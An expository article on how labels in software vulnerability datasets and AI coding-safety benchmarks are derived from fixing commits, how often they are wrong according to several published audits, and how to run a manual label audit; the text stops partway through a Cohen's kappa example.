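# Auditing the labels in safety benchmarks for AI coding models with methods from vulnerability datasets

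## Labels, proxies and fixing commits

A safety benchmark for AI coding models is a set of test items that measures whether a language model writes secure code, recognises insecure code, or refuses requests for malicious software. To score a model, the benchmark needs labels, such as "vulnerable", "secure" or "malicious request", which it treats as true of an item or an answer. Benchmark builders can seldom establish directly whether a label is true, so they infer it from a proxy, which is something easier to observe. For example, they may label a piece of code "vulnerable" because developers changed it while fixing a security flaw.

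A label audit checks a sample of labels against better evidence and counts the false ones. Researchers developed the method on vulnerability datasets, which are collections of code for training and testing software that finds security flaws. In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) sampled three real-world datasets and judged between 20% and 71% of the "vulnerable" labels wrong, depending on the dataset.

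### Vulnerabilities and their records

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program is an international effort to catalogue publicly known security flaws. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. In other words, an attacker can read private information, make unauthorized changes or put a service out of action. The definition also includes conditions that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy".

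Each catalogued flaw has an identifier and a CVE record. Numbering authorities, many of which supply the affected software, assign the identifiers and write the records. A record must name at least one product, describe the flaw in prose, cite a public source and state the flaw's type or cause. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) uses the same identifiers.

A record should classify the type of flaw using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of kinds of flaw. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. CWE-89, for example, is SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* distinguishes a CWE number, which names a type of flaw, from a CVE identifier, which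 names a particular flaw in a particular product.

### A commit and its diff

A commit is a recorded change to a program's source code, usually with a short message from the developer. Its diff marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. Unmarked lines are unchanged context. The commit below and its CVE identifier are invented (the CVE Program reserves the prefix CVE-1900- for examples).

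```
Fix SQL injection in user lookup (CVE-1900-0001)

 def find_user(db, name):
-    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
-    return db.execute(query)
+    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?"
+    return db.execute(query, (name,))

 def count_users(db):
-    result = db.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM users")
-    return result
+    return db.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM users")

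 def show_profile(db, request):
     return find_user(db, request["name"])
```

The old version of `find_user` inserts a website visitor's text directly into a database query. A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` changes the meaning of the query and receives every user's row. The new version fixes this by putting a placeholder in the query and sending the name to the database separately, as data. The developer also removed an unused variable from `count_users` while editing the file, but this was not part of the repair. `show_profile`, which passes the visitor's text to `find_user`, did not change.

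A fixing commit is a commit that repairs a vulnerability, and a dataset builder can turn one into labelled examples without understanding the flaw. The builder takes the file as it stood before the commit and labels every function that the commit changed "vulnerable" and the others "not vulnerable". Croft and colleagues describe this rule for Big-Vul, a dataset of 188,636 C and C++ functions. In the invented commit, the rule labels `find_user` correctly and `count_users` incorrectly. Whether the "not vulnerable" label for `show_profile` is correct depends on the dataset's definition of "vulnerable".

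### Stored labels and graded answers

In a detection benchmark, each piece of code has a stored label that the model must predict. For example, given the old version of `find_user`, the model should answer "vulnerable". The label is set before any model runs and is the same for every model, so an auditor only has to correct it once.

In a generation benchmark, the model receives a task, such as "write a function that looks up a user by name", and writes the code itself. A grader then assesses the code. It may be a static analyser (a tool that looks for risky patterns in source code without running it), a test suite, an exploit or another language model. The code has no existing label to look up, because it did not exist until the model wrote it. It is also unlikely to have a CVE entry, since under the CVE Program's rules, numbering authorities should not assign identifiers to flaws in products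 that were never publicly available. An auditor therefore has to examine the grader, and a grader that was accurate on one model's code may be less accurate on the next model's.

Detection and generation benchmarks also draw on different material. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, surveyed papers that leading software-engineering venues published in 2025. Detection studies relied mostly on C and C++ datasets such as Big-Vul and Devign, while generation studies mostly used Python tasks and commonly used static analysers as graders. An error rate measured on detection benchmarks therefore can't be assumed to hold for generation benchmarks.

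### Why benchmark builders use proxies

No procedure can certify that a piece of code is free of vulnerabilities, because that would require ruling out every attack, whereas one working exploit is enough to show that code is vulnerable. Mathematical proof can establish a stated property, such as that a program never writes outside a certain region of memory, but the CVE definition also counts violations of implicit policies, which nobody has written down in a provable form. The CVE Program also allows for unchanged code to become vulnerable, as when faster computers made some older cryptographic algorithms insecure, so any certificate of safety would need renewing.

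"Not vulnerable" in a dataset usually means only that nobody labelled the code vulnerable. For this reason, Croft and colleagues checked label accuracy only for code labelled vulnerable. *Beyond the Diff* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 503,332 functions, still lists as a limitation that functions untouched by a fix may contain unknown vulnerabilities. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that publicly disclosed vulnerabilities for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. They connect the increase to AI systems that find flaws faster than people can fix them. A dataset builder working a year earlier could have marked some of the affected code "not vulnerable" in good faith.

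"Vulnerable" labels are easier to support, though the support varies a good deal in strength and price. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, arrange the evidence by how much it settles. Applied to `find_user`, their ordering runs roughly as follows:

- The number CWE-89 on a record establishes that someone chose that category.
- The label "vulnerable" on the function establishes that someone asserted it, and leaves open which line is at fault and whether the assertion is right.
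- The diff establishes that a developer with the right to change the code did so to address the flaw. It does not establish that every changed line matters to security.
- A proof-of-concept exploit, here a script that sends `x' OR '1'='1` and gets back every row, demonstrates that an attacker can reach the flaw in the tested environment.

Working exploits are scarce. Nong and colleagues cite a finding that 78.9% of CVEs have no public proof of concept, and a benchmark whose builders processed 448 CVEs and kept 23 instances with working exploits. A fixing commit takes little work beyond downloading it and is better evidence than an unsupported assertion, which largely explains why so many datasets rely on fixing commits.

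Croft and colleagues sort the sources of vulnerability labels into four types: security vendors, developers, tools and synthetic construction. The vendors are the organizations that maintain vulnerability databases such as the NVD, whose records often link to patches. Big-Vul comes from such links. Developers record further fixes in commit histories and issue trackers, including fixes for flaws that no database lists. Devign searched commit histories by keyword and then filtered the results by hand. Vendor and developer sources both miss every flaw that nobody reported.

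Tools can label code without waiting for a report. D2A, another dataset, compares a static analyser's warnings before and after bug-fixing commits, and counts a warning that disappears as a vulnerability. These labels depend heavily on the analyser's accuracy. The synthetic programs in the Juliet collection avoid this problem because they are deliberately written with known vulnerable patterns. Their labels are correct by design, but the code is less varied than real software. Juliet is the only one of the four datasets that does not use fixing commits.

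### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a detection benchmark has 100 functions, 40 of them labeled "vulnerable", and a model flags 25 functions as vulnerable. The table compares the model's answers with the benchmark's original labels, and then with the labels after a hypothetical audit.

| Outcome | Model's answer | Label | Count, original labels | Count, after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
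| True positive | vulnerable | vulnerable | 20 | 15 |
| False positive | vulnerable | not vulnerable | 5 | 10 |
| False negative | not vulnerable | vulnerable | 20 | 15 |
| True negative | not vulnerable | not vulnerable | 55 | 60 |

A false positive is a false alarm, and a false negative is a vulnerable function that the model misses. Precision is the share of the model's alarms that are right (20 of 25, or 80%, under the original labels). Recall is the share of the vulnerable functions that the model catches (20 of 40, or 50%).

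The audit finds that ten of the 40 "vulnerable" labels are false, five on functions the model flagged and five on functions it did not. Correcting them lowers the model's precision to 60% (15 of 25) and leaves its recall at 50% (15 of 30). The model's answers are the same, but five of them had been counted as correct only because they matched false labels. When Croft and colleagues corrected the labels of their hand-checked test samples, a detector's precision also fell on all three real-world datasets, and its recall did not change significantly.

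Recall did not change in the invented case only because the false labels were split evenly between flagged and unflagged functions. If all ten had been on functions that the model flagged, recall would have dropped to a third (10 of 30).

The same terms apply to a grader when careful human reviewers supply the reference labels. Firouzi and Ghafari compared the static analyser CodeQL with human verdicts on model-written code and found that its recall was 0.34, so it missed about two thirds of the vulnerable samples. In a generation benchmark, each such miss counts as a secure answer and makes the model look safer than it is.

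### Wrong labels and ambiguous definitions

A label error is a label that is false under the benchmark's stated definition. The label "vulnerable" on `count_users` is an error under any sensible definition, because the function runs a fixed query and takes no text from the visitor.

The label on `show_profile` is harder to judge because it depends on the definition of "vulnerable". "Not vulnerable" is right if the term means that the function contains the faulty statement, but wrong if it means that an attacker can do damage by calling the function, because the visitor's text goes straight through to the flaw. Croft and colleagues faced the question of whether the caller of vulnerable code should also count as vulnerable, and tentatively treated their ambiguous cases as correct. An auditor who treated those cases as incorrect would report a higher error rate from the same evidence. Any figure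 for label accuracy should therefore be given with the definition used. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026) does this when it estimates the accuracy of one of its datasets at 79.8% "under the strict definition".

The definition of a vulnerability also changes over time. NVD's *Vulnerabilities* (2022) gives an older CVE wording that places the weakness in "computational logic (e.g., code)". In its 2026 rules, the CVE Program directs numbering authorities to count insecure default settings as vulnerabilities too, but acknowledges that these cases require judgment and lead to disputes. Under the same rules, an authority that cannot decide after a reasonable effort should assign an identifier anyway. This policy therefore puts some borderline cases in the catalogue before anyone builds a dataset from it.

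A clear definition can also mislead. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers judged each sample only for the CWE class that its task targeted. They could label a function "secure" because it was free of SQL injection, even if it wrote passwords to a public log. The label would be correct as defined, so an auditor should leave it unchanged but object to any headline claim that doesn't say the label covers only one CWE class.

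### From vulnerability datasets to coding-safety benchmarks

There is already some reason to think that the audits that exposed bad vulnerability labels can expose the corresponding errors in coding-safety benchmarks that take their labels from fixing commits. *VulContextBench* (2026) is a benchmark for coding agents, which are language models that read files and run commands on their own. It started from labels that name the commit where a vulnerability entered the code, and audited all 307 candidates against the history of each program. It kept the 111 that met its criteria, which included a real CVE with a real fix and a flaw that an attacker could reach in the version the agent would see. Methods for auditing vulnerability datasets are also still improving. *VulValidate* (2026) describes language-model agents that test a "vulnerable" label by running the code from before and after the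 fix and comparing its behaviour.

Methods for auditing vulnerability datasets may not work for generation benchmarks. An auditor of Big-Vul can open the fixing commit and check whether the changed lines relate to the flaw. Newly generated code has no fixing commit, so its label may instead come from an analyser's warning, a test derived from the developers' fix, or another model's classification.

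## How labels taken from fixing commits go wrong

Big-Vul's labelling rule, as Croft and colleagues describe it, has four steps:

1. Find the fix. Follow the patch links on CVE Details, a website that collects CVE records, to a commit in the program's history.
2. Take each file that the commit touched as it stood just before the commit.
3. Label every function with a changed line "vulnerable".
4. Label every other function in those files "not vulnerable".

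This produced about 10,900 "vulnerable" labels and 177,700 "not vulnerable" ones. Other dataset builders take fixes from different sources but otherwise follow the same procedure. For example, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) built *DiverseVul* by collecting 7,514 commits from two websites that track security issues and labelling the changed functions in the same way.

The rule gives correct labels only if the commit fixes a vulnerability, every function it changes contained that vulnerability, and nothing else in the same files is vulnerable. Commits often fail to meet these conditions.

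### Commits that repair no vulnerability

A mistake in step 1 leaves every "vulnerable" label from that commit unsupported. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, supplies 36% of the "vulnerable" functions in Big-Vul. Croft and colleagues found that most Chromium vulnerability reports in the dataset had been traced incorrectly because the project's main repository is not on GitHub. Chen and colleagues also found many Chromium and Android commits in Big-Vul that were unrelated to fixing vulnerabilities.

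Searching commit messages by keyword causes a different problem, because security words also have ordinary uses. D2A's search picked up commits that mention "memory" but do not fix an unsafe memory operation. Devign's builders had three security researchers read and vote on each commit their keywords matched, which took about 600 hours according to Chen and colleagues. Even so, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, judged that many of those commits fix no vulnerability. Devign's researchers also voted on whole commits, and every function changed by an accepted commit was labeled "vulnerable", so their review could not catch mistakes in step 3.

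Developers discussing a flaw may link to the commit that introduced it as well as the one that fixed it. Chen and colleagues discarded links from comments containing "introduced" or "first included", and checked by hand every commit that changed ten or more functions. If such checks miss a small commit that introduced a flaw, its labels are reversed, with the clean code from before the commit labeled "vulnerable" and the flawed code from after it labeled "not vulnerable".

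### Functions that changed but were never vulnerable

Even a genuine security fix usually changes more than the faulty code. It also includes follow-on edits, which are changes that the fix makes necessary or desirable in code that did not cause the flaw. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) gives the example of a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. A developer may fix it by adding the buffer's size to the inputs of the faulty function, and must then edit every function that calls it. If there are twelve callers and every changed function is labeled "vulnerable", one flaw produces thirteen such labels.

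Some follow-on edits only tidy the code. Croft and colleagues describe a Chromium commit that fixed a flaw that arose when a `read_only` setting was true. In the same commit, the developers also changed how the code expressed the false case, which was harmless, to avoid confusion.

Edits unrelated to the flaw get into the dataset because developers make tangled commits, which mix changes made for different purposes. In FFmpeg, a video-processing library, Croft and colleagues found a "vulnerable" label that was based on a line where a developer had replaced a constant with a named equivalent. Chen and colleagues found that functions in which only the spacing had changed made up 4% of the labels they sampled from DiverseVul and 6% of those from three older datasets. A script can filter out spacing changes before labelling, but it can't easily recognise a follow-on edit, because that requires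 understanding what the fix does.

Dataset builders can also introduce errors when they copy the code. *VulValidate* reports a Big-Vul entry that stores only 23 lines of a 129-line function and omits the invalid memory access. The label, which is correct for the full function, is wrong for the excerpt that a model would have to classify.

### Four labels from one Zstandard commit

A commit to Zstandard, Facebook's compression library, is an example of the rule applied to a genuine fix. MITRE's *CVE-2019-11922* (2019) describes a flaw in versions before 1.3.8 that could let an attacker write bytes out of bounds when the output buffer was smaller than recommended. The record links to commit 3e5cdf1, which changes four functions, and Big-Vul labels all four "vulnerable".

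According to *VulValidate*, the compressor checked for free space once, near the start of its output, and then wrote several tables into the buffer. For one type of table, the function `ZSTD_buildCTable` wrote a byte without checking for remaining space. If the earlier output had filled the buffer exactly, it wrote that byte just past the end.

The fix is a capacity check in that function, made in one hunk (a block of neighbouring changes) of the diff. The other three hunks add calls to `DEBUGLOG`, which only produces messages for developers.

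| Function | Part in the faulty write | Change in the commit | "Vulnerable" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ZSTD_buildCTable` | writes the byte | capacity check | confirmed |
| `ZSTD_compressSequences_internal` | calls `ZSTD_buildCTable` | debug logging | rejected |
| `ZSTD_encodeSequences` | none | debug logging | rejected |
| `ZSTD_encodeSequences_body` | none | debug logging | rejected |

These verdicts come from running the code. On an input chosen to fill the buffer at the wrong moment, the old version wrote one byte past a 192-byte buffer, while the fixed version stopped and reported that the buffer was too small. The lines the commit changed in the other three functions also ran in both versions and caused no fault.

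Like `show_profile` in the invented commit, `ZSTD_compressSequences_internal` calls the faulty code, so whether its label is right depends on whether the definition of "vulnerable" includes callers. Two of the four labels are right if it does, and only one if it doesn't.

The type of flaw is also in doubt. The CVE record's description identifies it as a race condition, in which the outcome depends on the timing of parallel operations, but its type field lists CWE-787, an out-of-bounds write. *VulValidate* gives the assigned type as CWE-362, a race condition, but attributes the overflow to the missing check. A dataset that copied CWE-362 would give the wrong type of flaw for the only function correctly labeled "vulnerable".

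### Flaws that span several functions

The overflow in Zstandard happens at one line, but other flaws arise from how several functions work together. Ding and colleagues mention race conditions, denial of service and command injection as common cases. If a fix changes all the functions involved, Big-Vul's rule labels each of them "vulnerable". Chen and colleagues count such a label as wrong when the function is only part of the flaw and a reader could not recognise it from that function alone. They found this in 10% of their DiverseVul sample, and note that Croft and colleagues would accept the same labels.

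Developers may also fix a flaw in a different function from the one that triggers the failure. Risse and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues that found this in about a quarter of the vulnerabilities studied. If the fix changes the file containing the triggering function but not the function itself, step 4 labels that function "not vulnerable".

Almost no function labelled "vulnerable" would meet a requirement that it be recognisable as such from its own code. Risse and colleagues accepted 151 labels across three datasets as correct, but found that a reader could not have identified any of the vulnerabilities from the function alone. One of the functions, from the machine-learning library TensorFlow, divides by an input called `num_splits` and crashes if the input is zero. Whether it can be zero depends on checks elsewhere in the program. The second half of Chen and colleagues' test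 would therefore exclude every label that Risse and colleagues accepted, so in practice the result depends on how a reviewer decides that a function is "only part" of a flaw.

### Unknown flaws in code labelled "not vulnerable"

Step 4 treats the absence of a report as evidence of safety. Croft and colleagues found identical functions in Big-Vul with opposite labels, and traced the conflicts to latent vulnerabilities, which are flaws that exist in the code before anyone knows about them. A function with such a flaw might be wrongly labeled "not vulnerable" because a fix touched another part of its file. When someone later reports the flaw, the dataset includes the same code again as "vulnerable".

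Only about 0.1% of Big-Vul's entries have conflicting labels of this kind, but this is a poor measure of how many flaws are still hidden, because a conflict appears only if someone eventually found the flaw and the dataset's builders collected its fix. In an earlier study of a different dataset, Croft and colleagues found at least twice as many latent vulnerabilities as known ones. Big-Vul has so many "not vulnerable" functions that a 1% error rate among them would mean almost 1,800 false labels.

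Combining datasets exposes more conflicting labels. *VulValidate* compared functions from Big-Vul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, ignoring comments and spacing, and found that 10.5% of the distinct functions labelled "vulnerable" were also labelled "not vulnerable". Most of these conflicts were between datasets. A conflict alone doesn't show which label is wrong. The function may have a real flaw that was missed in one dataset, or it may be harmless and have been labelled "vulnerable" only because a fixing commit changed it.

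Some builders also include the repaired version of each changed function as a "not vulnerable" example, which assumes that the repair worked. *VulValidate* reports a DiverseVul function that overflows both before and after its supposed fix. In Devign, some identical code received both labels. Developers often maintain several branches, or parallel versions, of a program, and the builders sometimes recognised a fix on one branch but treated the same fix on another as an ordinary change.

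Risse and colleagues examined 90 functions labelled "not vulnerable" and, for 82 of them, could devise a surrounding program in which the function would be vulnerable. They did not test whether the functions were vulnerable in the programs they came from, so this is not an error rate. But it means that a function can seldom be labelled "not vulnerable" without considering the program around it.

### What the audits found

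All the audits below examined only "vulnerable" labels. They also cover CVEfixes and CrossVul, which take their fixes from NVD records as Big-Vul does, and SVEN, a small dataset whose builders labelled 1,606 functions by hand.

| Audit | Labels checked | When a label counts as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croft and colleagues | 70 per dataset | The changed lines are relevant to the reported flaw or warning; ambiguous cases, such as callers, count as right | Big-Vul 54.3%, Devign 80.0%, D2A 28.6% |
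| Risse and colleagues | 100 per dataset | The function is the source of the flaw; callers do not count | Big-Vul 39%, Devign 47%, DiverseVul 65% |
| Chen and colleagues | 50 from DiverseVul; 50 from Big-Vul, CVEfixes and CrossVul together | The flaw is in this function and not spread over several; callers do not count | DiverseVul 60%, Big-Vul 25%, CVEfixes 51.7%, CrossVul 47.8% |
| Ding and colleagues | 50 per dataset or labelling rule | Same test as Chen and colleagues | SVEN 94%, Devign 24%, PrimeVul 86% and 92% under its two rules |
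| *VulValidate* | All 35,849 in three datasets | Running the function exposes a real defect that it causes, even if the CVE record describes another | Big-Vul 40.5%, DiverseVul 55.7%, PrimeVul 92.2% |

Ding and colleagues also give a range of 25% to 60% for datasets that nobody checked by hand. They took those figures from Chen and colleagues, so the range is not an independent measurement.

Many of the tests in *VulValidate* were inconclusive, so its percentages need to be read differently from the rest. Across the three datasets, it confirmed 57.2% of the labels, corrected 19.0% to "not vulnerable", left 22.3% undecided and could not get a usable run for the remaining 1.5%. Undecided labels may be right or wrong, so even if every verdict it reached is correct, the true share of right labels could be anywhere from 40.5% to 56.6% in Big-Vul and from 55.7% to 89.4% in DiverseVul. The datasets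 also differ so much that the overall 57.2% is a poor guide to any one of them.

### Why the figures disagree

The estimates for Big-Vul range from 25% to 54.3%, partly because of sampling. Chen and colleagues' percentages for Big-Vul are consistent with a sample of only 32 functions, eight of which had correct labels. A sample that small gives a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 42%, which includes the 39% that Risse and colleagues found.

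All 70 Big-Vul functions in the Croft audit are among the 100 in the Risse audit, so sampling cannot explain the gap between their results. *VulValidate* found that the two sets of verdicts agree on 77.1% of the shared functions, which leaves 16 disagreements. Its figure for chance agreement implies that Croft and colleagues accepted 38 of the 70 labels and Risse and colleagues accepted 26, so 14 of the 16 disagreements are labels that only Croft and colleagues accepted. Random reviewing mistakes would be unlikely to fall so heavily on one side, so a difference in standards is the more likely cause.

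Risse and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap, but the second is mistaken. The first is that Croft and colleagues more readily accepted the label "vulnerable" for functions that call vulnerable code, which fits how they treated ambiguous cases. The second is that Croft and colleagues assessed all functions, including those labelled "not vulnerable", whose labels are more likely to be right. But Croft and colleagues say in two places that they assessed only functions labelled "vulnerable".

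Differing definitions probably don't fully explain why estimates of Devign's label accuracy range from 80% (Croft and colleagues) to 47% (Risse and colleagues) and 24% (Ding and colleagues). The auditors also disagree about which commits are security fixes. Croft and colleagues attributed errors in 5 of their 70 labels to a misidentified fix, whereas Risse and colleagues did so for 27 of their 100. This accounts for about 20 of the 33 percentage points between their estimates. Devign gives no CVE identifiers, so a reviewer often has to decide from the commit whether a developer was closing a security hole or repairing an ordinary bug. Croft and colleagues wrote that, among their real-world datasets, only Devign's builders had attempted manual checking, but Ding and colleagues called that checking "highly inaccurate". The 80% figure looks too high to rely on, since two later audits with stricter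 definitions found that fewer than half the labels were correct.

Unlike the other audits, *VulValidate* accepts any real defect in the labelled function as confirmation of the label. It reached a verdict on 92 of the 100 Big-Vul functions that Risse and colleagues had checked, and disagreed with them on 21. In 17 of those cases, it confirmed a label that they had rejected. They had rejected ten of the 17 because they judged that the commit was not a security fix, and the other seven because they placed the reported flaw in another function. Both verdicts can be correct, because a function may contain a defect unrelated to the CVE that led the dataset's builders to it. The label is then correct by chance, which is good enough for a benchmark that tests whether models can recognize vulnerable code, but not for one that tests whether they can identify the particular flaw.

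### Stricter labelling rules

Croft and colleagues observed that correct labels typically came from simple, focused commits. Ding and colleagues used a similar idea to build PrimeVul, which merges Big-Vul, CVEfixes, CrossVul and DiverseVul and relabels their functions under two narrower rules. Under the first, a function is "vulnerable" if it is the only one that a security-related commit changed. Under the second, a function is "vulnerable" if the NVD description of the flaw names it, or names a file in which it is the only changed function.

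The sampled labels were 86% accurate under the single-function rule and 92% under the NVD rule, close to the 94% for SVEN's manual labels. *VulValidate* later confirmed 92.2% of PrimeVul's "vulnerable" labels and corrected 1.5%. The single-function rule prevents most errors from follow-on and unrelated edits, but a label can still be wrong if the commit was not a security fix.

PrimeVul's rules also discard correct labels. The Zstandard commit fails the single-function rule because it changes four functions. It fails the NVD rule because NVD's *CVE-2019-11922 Detail* (2019) refers only to "the one-pass compression functions of Zstandard" and names no specific function or file. The rules therefore discard the true label on `ZSTD_buildCTable` along with the three false ones. They also favour flaws that developers can repair in one place, and a model's score on those may not carry over to flaws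 whose repair involves several functions.

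## Reviewing a sample of labels by hand

Most of the accuracy figures for Big-Vul, Devign and DiverseVul come from people reading code. A manual audit of this kind has six steps:

1. Write down what the label claims.
2. Draw a random sample of labels.
3. Collect the evidence for each one.
4. Have two people judge every label independently, each writing a reason note (a short explanation of why the label is right or wrong).
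5. Measure how often the two agree.
6. Settle the disagreements.

### What the label claims

Reviewers need a more specific question than "Is this function vulnerable?", which two people can interpret differently. Croft and colleagues asked only whether the changed lines were relevant to the reported flaw, not whether an attacker could exploit it. Risse and colleagues asked whether the function was the source of the flaw.

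These two questions would have different answers if the invented SQL injection had been repaired differently. Suppose the developer had left `find_user` alone and made `show_profile` reject any name containing a quotation mark. Big-Vul's rule would label `show_profile` "vulnerable" because it changed. A reviewer asking Croft and colleagues' question would probably accept that label, since the new line relates directly to the flaw. When a check in either the calling or the called function would fix a flaw, Risse and colleagues counted only the called function as vulnerable. Under that rule, both the label on `show_profile` and the "not vulnerable" label on `find_user` are wrong.

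*VulValidate* distinguishes three questions: whether the function has a real defect, whether that defect is the one in the CVE record, and whether the commit repaired it. Reviewers who record an answer to each can later report label accuracy under more than one definition without rereading the code.

### How many labels to sample

Croft and colleagues drew 70 labels at random from each dataset, aiming for a margin of error of 10 percentage points at 90% confidence. The usual formula for the sample size is

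n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

where e is the margin of error, p is the share of labels that are right, and z depends on the confidence level (1.645 for 90%, 1.96 for 95%). Nobody knows p before the audit, so auditors set it to 0.5, which gives the largest n. The result is 1.645² × 0.25 / 0.1² = 67.7, so 68 labels are enough and 70 is the next round number. The same margin at 95% confidence takes 97 labels, close to the 100 per dataset that Risse and colleagues reviewed. A margin of 5 points at 95% confidence takes 385. The size of the dataset hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

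After the review, the auditor can calculate a confidence interval from the actual result. Croft and colleagues accepted 38 of their 70 Big-Vul labels, or 54.3%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, runs from about 43% to 65%. Big-Vul has about 10,900 "vulnerable" labels, so the number of correct ones could be roughly 4,700 to 7,100. This range accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes the reviewers made in judging the commits.

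The formula also assumes that the auditor draws labels one by one. Drawing whole commits makes the review faster, because a reviewer who has understood a commit can quickly judge all its functions, but labels from the same commit tend to be right or wrong together. *Mono* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system that uses language models to clean vulnerability datasets, describes a commit for CVE-2018-5269 that produced 15 labels in the MegaVul dataset, 14 of them wrong. An auditor would learn much less about the dataset from those 15 labels than from 15 drawn separately.

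If a benchmark combines several sources, the auditor needs a sample from each source whose error rate they want to report. Splitting 70 labels evenly among five sources leaves 14 for each, and the margin of error for a single source grows to about 26 percentage points at 95% confidence.

Samples of this size are also poorly suited to checking "not vulnerable" labels, where errors may be rare. If reviewers check 70 such labels from Big-Vul and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 4.2% at 95% confidence, which would mean more than 7,000 false labels. The rate could be higher still if reviewers miss flaws in the code they check.

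### What the reviewers must see

In a second round of review, Risse and colleagues recorded why none of the 151 labels they had accepted could be confirmed from the function alone. In 73 cases the flaw depended on what another function did, and in 64 on the values that callers passed in. The remaining 14 depended on global settings, type declarations or the environment in which the program ran.

*VULPO* (2025) describes a typical case, CVE-2025-21982, in which a function calls a helper, `devm_kasprintf`, and uses the result without checking for `NULL`. The helper can fail because it relies on a second helper that returns `NULL` when memory runs out, but nothing in the function shows this. An experienced kernel developer may already know it, so whether a flaw is visible "from the function alone" depends partly on who is reading.

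Gao and colleagues came close to the same result on a larger scale. Their system found the root cause wholly inside the changed function for only 11% of 4,467 CVEs. This figure may be above zero partly because they asked where the cause was, rather than whether a reader could recognise it. A language model also made the classifications, and experts accepted 84% of the 50 root-cause explanations they checked.

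Reviewers therefore need the whole program as it stood before the fix, to follow calls in both directions, along with the full diff, the commit message and any vulnerability report. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026), an audit of the weakness types in NVD records, notes that the decisive evidence may appear only in an advisory, the patch, the code or a sanitizer trace (a report from a tool that checks a running program for errors such as invalid memory access). Developers' discussions of a proposed fix also help. Gao and colleagues traced 1,059 patches on GitHub and found that these discussions averaged 70 words before 2020 and about 145 afterwards, while commit messages stayed at around 29. For CVE-2022-1122, the discussion showed which of three similar commits mattered to security.

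CVE descriptions can be misleading. Gao and colleagues' system searched for 13 steps without success because of a vague hint in the description of CVE-2023-51074, and it finished in two steps once they removed the hint. They also withheld CVE descriptions when first classifying patches, because descriptions tend to emphasize a flaw's impact over the details of the fix. Croft and colleagues' reviewers read the description before the code. Reading the diff first would be an easy precaution for human reviewers, though neither team tested whether the order changes reviewers' verdicts.

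A reviewer cannot count the proxy that produced a label as evidence that the label is correct. If a function was labelled "vulnerable" because a fixing commit changed it, for example, the reviewer has to find out what the change did.

### Two review protocols

Croft and colleagues' review had five steps:

1. Extract the information about the vulnerability and its fixing commit, including the CVE identifier for Big-Vul and the static analyser's trace for D2A.
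2. Read the commit message and the vulnerability description or trace, to understand the flaw and the fix.
3. Examine the changed lines in the labelled function, then the whole function, and judge whether the changes are relevant to the flaw.
4. If they seem irrelevant, examine the rest of the commit to find the changes that matter and work out why this function is not among them.
5. Discuss the labels on which the reviewers disagree and reach a consensus.

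Two authors, with two to five years of security experience, reviewed the samples independently and recorded their reasons. The fourth step applies only to labels that a reviewer is inclined to reject, so reviewers are less likely to discover their mistake when they accept a label too quickly than when they reject one too quickly.

In the review by Risse and colleagues, two security researchers independently opened each commit, read the CVE report if there was one, and had 15 minutes to label the function "vulnerable" or "secure" and write a short explanation. If only one decided in time, they discussed the function and agreed on a verdict. They recorded "no decision" only if both ran out of time. Reviewing 300 functions took more than 150 hours, or at least half an hour per function.

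They left only three functions undecided, all from Devign, which gives no CVE identifiers. This is surprisingly few, since Gao and colleagues estimate that about one in six CVEs in MegaVul cannot be decided from the code without running it, even with the rest of the program available. In CVE-2022-20500, for example, an uncaught error could send the system into an endless loop of restarts, but the original code followed normal Java practice and looked valid.

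The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Gao and colleagues asked whether the original code gives clear evidence of a flaw. Risse and colleagues' reviewers could see the developers' fix and infer the flaw from it. Some of their "vulnerable" verdicts may therefore rest on trust that the developers were fixing a real flaw. Reviewers can record this in a reason note, for example by stating whether they traced a path to the flaw or relied on the commit message.

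Knowing earlier verdicts can also sway reviewers. When Nong and colleagues rechecked 808 papers they had excluded from their literature survey, they hid the original reason for each exclusion, calling it "the strongest anchor available to a second reader". Gao and colleagues had three experts judge 500 patches without seeing how the system had classified them.

If an audit covers only items labeled "vulnerable", the auditor can't blind the reviewers in this way, because they know every label before they start. The auditor could hide the labels by mixing in changed functions that the dataset labels "not vulnerable", without telling the reviewers which are which.

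### Ambiguous cases

Croft and colleagues counted two kinds of ambiguous cases as correct. In the first, the location of the flaw was debatable, as with callers of vulnerable code. In the second, the report did not contain enough information to trace the flaw. Risse and colleagues applied the called-function rule to the first kind and allowed "no decision" for the second.

Croft and colleagues' 54.3% for Big-Vul is therefore best read as a high estimate, even for the question they asked. It is more informative to keep "ambiguous" as a separate verdict and report two results, one counting every ambiguous label as wrong and the other counting every one as correct. For example, if six of the 38 accepted labels had been ambiguous, the range would be 46% to 54%. Calculated the same way, Risse and colleagues' figure for Devign is 47% to 50%, because three labels were undecided.

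### Cohen's kappa

Two reviewers who guess will still agree on some labels. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

The 70 Big-Vul functions that both teams judged make a convenient example. The agreement figures in *VulValidate* imply these counts:

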